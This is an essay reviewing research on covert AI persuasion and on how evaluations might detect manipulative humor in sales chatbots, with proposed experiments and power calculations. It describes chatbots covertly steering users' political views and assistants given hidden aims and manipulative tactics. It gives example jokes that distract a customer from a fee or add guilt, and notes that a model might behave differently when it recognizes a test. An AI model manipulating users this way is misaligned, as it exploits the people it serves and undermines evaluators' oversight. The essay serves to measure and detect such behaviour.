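Most of these experiments paid people to have a conversation designed to change their minds. Ordinary users can change the subject or close the app. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters by building a general-purpose chatbot and paying 3,160 American voters to use it.

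After four ordinary weeks, the chatbot began arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to argue against each person's existing view, but only briefly and only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The results were:

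| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert arguments failed partly because few people heard them. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

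People who did hear the arguments weren't much more persuaded, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments were open.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for a covert conversation within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This group wasn't randomly selected, so the estimate is rough, but persuasion does fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

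Subtlety didn't completely hide the attempt, either. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that a company pushing harder would be easier to catch and would lose more customers. Still, some companies could persuade people more effectively than this experiment did, for instance by training a model for persuasion instead of just changing its instructions. But opinions on many political issues would be harder to influence than opinions on basic income, on which few Americans have firm views.

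A shop's assistant doesn't face the main obstacle, because customers ask about the warranty themselves and every sales conversation gives it a chance to persuade. Another part of the same research shows how much this helps. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably, attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on attitudes to basic income. The results are therefore more reassuring about politics than about shopping or anything else people ask an AI for advice about.

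Even very effective humor would add little to an AI's political persuasion in ordinary use. If humor made an AI 27% more persuasive, as the instruction to use facts did in 2025, the effect of an open conversation would rise from 0.36 to 0.46 standard deviations, but the covert effect only from 0.034 to 0.043.

Humor might do more to affect how often people come back. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Jokes fit into almost any conversation, while arguments about basic income don't. An amusing chatbot might also keep some of the users that a biased one would lose. But keeping users may not be enough to persuade them. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but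 were no more persuaded.

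## How could an evaluation detect manipulative humor?

An evaluation has to establish whether an AI joked, whether the joke served an aim against the user's interest, and whether it changed what the user did. Transcripts can help establish the first two, but only an experiment can establish the third, because a transcript doesn't show what the user would have done without the joke. The main published tests of AI manipulation don't label jokes in an AI's replies, so nobody yet knows how well their methods would work for humor.

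### An audit of 6,000 conversations

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted how often language models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They took 40 questions from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. A language model played the user in 15 different styles, such as arguing or venting. Five models played the assistant, both with and without an instruction to be persuasive, which made 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2).

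Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It found at least one technique even in replies written without the instruction to persuade (7,654 of 7,657).

A test that flags nearly every reply can't separate good advice from manipulation, so its results don't show that models manipulate people almost every time they answer. The most common technique Poungpeth and colleagues found, in 69% of replies, was "logical appeal". Their example is an explanation of how nicotine patches work. An assistant that explained why a repair would cost more than a new washing machine would presumably get the same label. They also caution that a message that uses a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

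Two people also labeled 53 of the replies. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was .847 when they pooled all the labels (the micro average) but .597 when they weighted every technique equally (the macro average). The gap suggests the two people agreed less about rare techniques. Manipulative jokes are probably rare, so .597 is the better guide to how well people would agree about them. Even .597 may be too high, because the paper reports these figures after describing how the two people resolved their disagreements.

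At least one of the AI judge's labels apparently matched a person's in 52 of the 53 replies, but only 58% of its individual labels did. The judge can therefore show that a reply contains some technique, but it is often wrong about which one.

The audit's appendix doesn't list the 40 techniques or show a label for humor. The list comes from earlier work by Yi Zeng and colleagues. The technique names reprinted in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) include complimenting, storytelling and positive emotional appeal, but not joking. The closest may be "alliance building", which *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) defines as creating relationships or rapport to amplify influence. A judge might apply that label to a friendly joke, but also to every persuasive use of "we".

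Adding humor to the list wouldn't be enough, because the judge could name only three techniques and might choose logic, framing and encouragement, leaving out humor.

### What other tests would make of a joke

Four other projects come close to testing for manipulative humor. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts for six "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 messages written in the voice of emotionally attached users to examine whether models' replies encouraged the attachment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, and gave some versions of the AI a hidden aim and a list of 17 manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind,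 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and counted how often it used eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency.

None of them labels jokes in the AI's replies. *INTIMA* has a "funny" category, but it covers users' messages about the assistant's sense of humor. Its ten labels for replies cover other things, such as seeming human, agreeing too readily and sending the user to a professional.

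The sock joke, which distracts a customer from a $60 charge, would probably pass all four tests. The nearest recognized dark pattern is hidden costs, which Kran and colleagues left out because chatbots rarely dealt with prices, but a shop's assistant deals with them regularly. They also left out "confirmshaming", or making people feel bad about saying no, because chatbots seldom did it, but the neighbor joke works in roughly that way. Akbulut and colleagues might catch the neighbor joke as an appeal to guilt, unless their judge dismissed it as harmless teasing.

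Friendly jokes could cause the opposite problem. *DarkBench* counts attempts to foster a sense of friendship as "user retention", and the closest tactic in *The Hidden Puppet Master* is flattery that makes people like the speaker. A judge looking for either might flag the laundry joke just because it is charming, even though it is an honest reminder that the assistant is a machine.

### How far can we trust the labels?

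The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *DarkBench*, three AI judges scored the same replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found dark patterns in 32% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43% and GPT-4o in 48%. The paper's headline figure of 48% matches only GPT-4o's rate. For user retention, the category closest to friendly joking, the rates were 49%, 73% and 77%, in the same order.

The judges also agreed with people much more on some categories than on others. Kappa was at least .90 for harmful content, between .62 and .72 for user retention, and only .42 to .56 for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming to rephrase it. Judging the purpose of a joke seems more like judging sneaking than like spotting harmful content such as a dangerous diet plan.

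Using several AI judges helps somewhat. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied *INTIMA*'s labels with three judges instead of the original one, and all three ratings differed from one another in only about 1.6% of cases. But each judge could choose only low, medium or high, so at least two would often agree by chance. Several judges can also make the same mistake, especially about humor, where AI judges tend to overvalue novelty.

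Difficult cases are the main problem. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set. The harder set contained only replies that an earlier judge had flagged, and none were obviously innocent, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary conversations. Jokes are likely to be hard cases, though, because judging them depends so much on context.

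Shen and colleagues' results suggest that people can tell where an assistant is steering someone more easily than they can name its tactics. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of 98 replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of .47. They agreed much more about how strongly the assistant was pursuing its hidden aim, with an alpha of .80, but the comparison is rough because they rated this in only 17 conversations.

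Researchers can avoid the difficulty when they control the assistant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings about manipulation and took the tactics from the manipulative assistant's records. Outsiders don't have those records, and the paper describes reliable detection from the conversation alone as an open problem.

### Labels for timing, target and function

A label that says only "humor" would put the breakdown joke, which makes a sound argument memorable, in the same group as the sock joke. A judge should mark the exact words of each joke and then record three more things:

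- timing, meaning what comes just before and after the joke, such as a price, an exclusion, a refusal or a request to decide
- target, meaning whom or what the joke makes fun of
- function, meaning what the joke does in the conversation, such as illustrating a reason, softening bad news, drawing attention away from a fact, adding pressure, or just being friendly

Here is how the washing machine shop's jokes might come out:

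| Joke | Timing | Target | Likely function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Before a recommendation | The assistant | Being friendly |
| Cupboard | After bad news | The old machine | Softening the news |
| Breakdown | After the prices | The plan | Illustrating a reason |
| Sock | Between a charge and a request to buy | The plan | Drawing attention away from the charge |
| Neighbor | After a refusal | The customer's worries about the neighbors | Adding pressure |

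Timing should be the easiest label to agree on, because it mostly requires reading the neighboring sentences. Function needs interpretation, so the judge should label it last and cite the words that support the choice. A fairly simple check for distraction is whether the joke follows a fact that matters to the decision, and whether the assistant repeats that fact before asking for an answer.

Judges also need information that isn't in the conversation. The sock joke looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know that repair visits are common or that another plan has no charge. A different judge could read a copy with the jokes removed and decide whether the recommendation suited the customer. Otherwise, a judge who found a joke funny might also think better of the advice, which is the effect the evaluation is meant to detect.

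It is less obvious whether judges should see the shop's instructions. A judge who knows about a sales target may mistake ordinary pleasantries for manipulation, while one who doesn't may miss why the assistant keeps changing the subject. It seems best to have judges label the joke's function both before and after they see the instructions. If most of the "manipulative" labels appear only the second time, those labels depend more on the judges' suspicion of the shop than on the jokes.

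A judge could miss a dry joke or count an exclamation mark and an emoji as humor. It could also classify a joke by its wording instead of its function. Pairs of nearly identical conversations would expose this error. In one version, the assistant makes the sock joke and asks for the order. In the other, it makes the same joke, repeats the $60 charge and then asks for the order. A judge that gives both jokes the same function is classifying them by their wording.

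A judge that sees one reply at a time can also miss the delayed effects of humor. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) warns that once an AI has built trust and rapport, people may accept suggestions they would otherwise question. A joke in the first message could therefore make someone more likely to accept a plan that the assistant recommends, without joking, twenty messages later. Judges should read the whole conversation, though even then they could only guess whether the early joke made a difference.

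When manipulative jokes are rare, many of a judge's alarms will be false. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) labeled about 10,600 turns in conversations about charitable giving and found bait-and-switch, a sales trick, only once. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies contain a manipulative joke, and a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. It would flag 90 manipulative jokes and 495 innocent replies, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. The flags would still be useful for choosing which conversations people should read, but not for publishing a rate of manipulation. People would also have to read some unflagged conversations to find out what the judge missed.

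### Why counting manipulative jokes isn't enough

Even if an evaluation labeled every manipulative joke correctly, it wouldn't show whether the jokes influenced people. In the public policy part of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, a version of Gemini instructed to use manipulative cues used them in 30.3% of its replies, and a version given only a covert goal used them in 8.8%, but the two changed people's beliefs and actions about equally.

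People were less likely to move toward the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and an AI may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. Still, an evaluation that counts manipulative cues could rate an assistant that makes many clumsy jokes as more manipulative than one that makes a single effective joke.

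Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to their conversations. They compared the nine resulting scores with how far each person's belief had moved on a 100-point scale. Eight of the scores had almost no relation to the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of only .14.

This is slightly unfair because designers built the detectors to recognize manipulative language, not to predict its effects, and because Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction, including away from the AI's goal. But a company still couldn't use such a detector to show that its jokes were harmless.

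Asking a language model to predict people's reactions works better, but not well enough. Four models predicted each person's final rating from the conversation. The predicted and actual changes correlated at .38 to .46, but the typical error was about 20 points, larger than the average change in people's beliefs, which was about 16 points. Predicting the effect of one joke would probably be harder.

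### Crossing jokes with good and bad advice

The most useful experiment would randomly vary whether the advice is good or bad and whether it comes with a joke. This is close to the older studies that tested strong and weak arguments with and without humor, but it would measure what people choose as well as what they think.

The joking and plain versions should contain the same facts, in the same order and at the same length, so that the joke doesn't take the place of any reasons. The best replacement for the joke is a friendly remark without humor. For the laundry joke, the assistant might say it is glad to help with such an important purchase.

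Researchers could use 20 or more jokes, pretested for funniness, including some that carry an argument and some that follow an unwelcome fact. They could then test whether the label for a joke's function predicts its effect on people. If jokes labeled as distracting made people accept more bad advice, and jokes labeled as illustrating a reason didn't, companies could use the labels as a quick way to flag possible manipulation.

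The choices should involve real money. Each participant could receive $5, keep whatever they don't spend, and choose between two repair plans for a simulated washing machine that might break down. The plans cover exactly the same repairs, but one costs 10 cents a month for a year and the other costs 70 cents for the whole year. The first plan costs 50 cents more in total, so recommending it would be bad advice and recommending the second would be good advice. Because the coverage is identical, even a cautious person would have no reason to prefer the first plan, and participants can check this with simple arithmetic.

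Fifty cents is a small loss, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment. In their studies, participants could give up part of a small bonus to donate, invest or try a food supplement. They didn't learn until the end that the charities, investments and supplements were made up. A choice between real payments would avoid some of that deception, and researchers could refund any losses afterwards.

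The website should also record whether people check the advice. It could offer a page with the full terms and record who opens it, for how long, and whether they ask the assistant about the total price. Suppose people who hear a joke open the page less often but choose equally well. The joke hasn't worsened their choices in this task, but it might if the trap were harder to notice.

A follow-up a week later would show whether people had learned something or just gone along with the assistant. Researchers could ask them what the plans cost and then offer a similar choice with no assistant. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation and say they don't know how long the changes lasted.

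The experiment would have to run in more than one setting. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and that people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US. The effects of humor probably vary between settings even more than the effects of argument do, so a joke that is harmless in a British shop could mislead customers elsewhere.

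### When more people say yes but choose worse

Suppose the experiment produces these invented results:

| Version | Accept good advice | Accept bad advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| With jokes | 84% | 52% | 32 points |

If half the advice is good, jokes raise overall acceptance from 60% to 68%. Out of every 100 people in each column, the jokes led 4 more to accept good advice and 12 more to accept bad advice, so discernment (the gap between the two rates) fell by 8 points. A company that tracked only sales would be pleased with the jokes because it would miss this drop.

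The jokes' effect on customers depends on how often the assistant gives good advice. Suppose customers gain as much from a good decision as they lose from a bad one. The jokes would then leave them better off overall if more than 75% of the advice were good, because the extra good decisions would outweigh the extra mistakes. This is a reason to fix the advice before banning the jokes, but it does little to help customers of a shop that gives bad advice on purpose.

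Percentages can also exaggerate a loss of judgment, because when 80% of people already accept the good advice, acceptance has little room to rise. Suppose jokes made everyone equally more willing to say yes, by enough to raise acceptance of bad advice from 40% to 52%. On the usual bell-curve assumption, acceptance of good advice would rise to about 87%. Discernment would then fall by about 5 points, although people were no worse at telling good advice from bad. In the table, acceptance of good advice reached only 84%, so the jokes did make people somewhat worse at telling the two apart. Researchers should report both acceptance rates, not just the gap.

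### How many people would it take?

To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To test whether a joke changes the gap between good and bad advice, which takes four groups, the 2 becomes a 4:

n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

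For effects as large as the averages in Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis, the numbers are:

| What the experiment is meant to detect | d | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on persuasion (r = .13) | 0.26 | 229 | 458 |
| Average effect on intentions (r = .09) | 0.18 | 481 | 962 |
| Change in the gap between good and bad advice | 0.26 | 457 | 1,828 |

The table uses unrounded values of d and assumes that everyone finishes. If 30% of people skipped the follow-up a week later, the last experiment would have to start with about 2,600 people.

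Yes-or-no choices carry less information than ratings, so detecting the invented 8-point fall in discernment would take even more people, about 960 in each of the four groups, or nearly 3,850 in all. Recruiting that many would be expensive but possible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than twice as many.

A study would need fewer participants if each person received ten recommendations, five good and five bad, from either a joking assistant or a plain one. This design also measures discernment more directly, because it shows whether the same person can tell good advice from bad. If each decision were independent, about 190 people per group would be enough to detect the 8-point fall. Real decisions aren't independent, since some people trust every assistant and some trust none, so researchers would need a small pilot study to work out the true number. They should also wait until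 the end to tell participants which advice was good, because participants would learn from the feedback whether to trust the assistant.

An experiment that is too small could be worse than none, because a company that found no significant loss of discernment might advertise its jokes as safe. With four groups of 50 people and one choice per person, the 95% margin of error on the change in discernment would be about 25 points, so a result of zero would be compatible with a loss of up to about 25 points. The company should report the largest loss that its results can't rule out.

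### Does the AI joke more when it has something to sell?

A joke that distracts someone from a fee could do so by accident. That would seem less likely if the model joked more when it had a sales target, and even more when its case was weak.

Researchers could test this without asking anyone to buy anything. They would give a model the same customer questions about many products, some good value and some poor. In half the conversations, its instructions would be to explain the arguments for the plan to a trainee. In the other half, they would be to sell the plan to a customer and meet a monthly target. The model has to argue for the plan either way, but only the sales instructions reward it for getting a yes. Neither set of instructions would mention humor. The share of conversations with a joke might look like this, again with invented numbers:

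| Instructions | Good plan | Poor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the plan to a trainee | 10% | 12% |
| Meet a sales target | 14% | 28% |

The sales target adds 4 points when the plan is good and 16 when it is poor. With 1,000 conversations in each cell, the margin of error on that 12-point difference would be a little over 4 points, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers would need to vary the products and customers widely, because 1,000 nearly identical chats about one washing machine would be much weaker evidence.

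Other explanations would still be possible. A sales instruction may lead a model to imitate salespeople, who joke a lot whatever they are selling. This could explain the extra jokes about good plans, but it explains less well why the model joked so much more about bad ones. A model with few good arguments may also turn to small talk, which is why the trainee conversations matter as a comparison. Extra jokes right after the exclusions would suggest an attempt to distract the customer from them, while extra jokes at the start of a conversation would suggest imitation of a cheerful salesperson.

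Studies show that changing a model's instructions can change its style in this way. When Poungpeth and colleagues told models to be persuasive, the share of replies that invited people to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%, and framing became much more common. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, a model given only a covert goal used manipulative cues in nearly one reply in eleven, although its instructions prohibited deception. Neither study counted jokes, but the same comparisons would work for them.

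Simulated customers make this test cheap, but they may distort its results. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues when Gemini talked to simulated participants than to real ones. A model might also joke less if it recognized it was being tested. It would therefore be worth repeating a small part of the experiment with people and comparing the results with a shop's real conversations where customers have agreed to this.

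A positive result wouldn't prove that the model had a motive in the way a person does, or show what, if anything, it intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) described work on measuring language models' incentives and intentions as preliminary. But a shop can act without knowing what its assistant intends. It could run the same test before and after training the assistant on sales data. If the share of fee mentions followed by a joke rose from 2% to 9%, someone should find out why, even if nobody at the company had asked for jokes.
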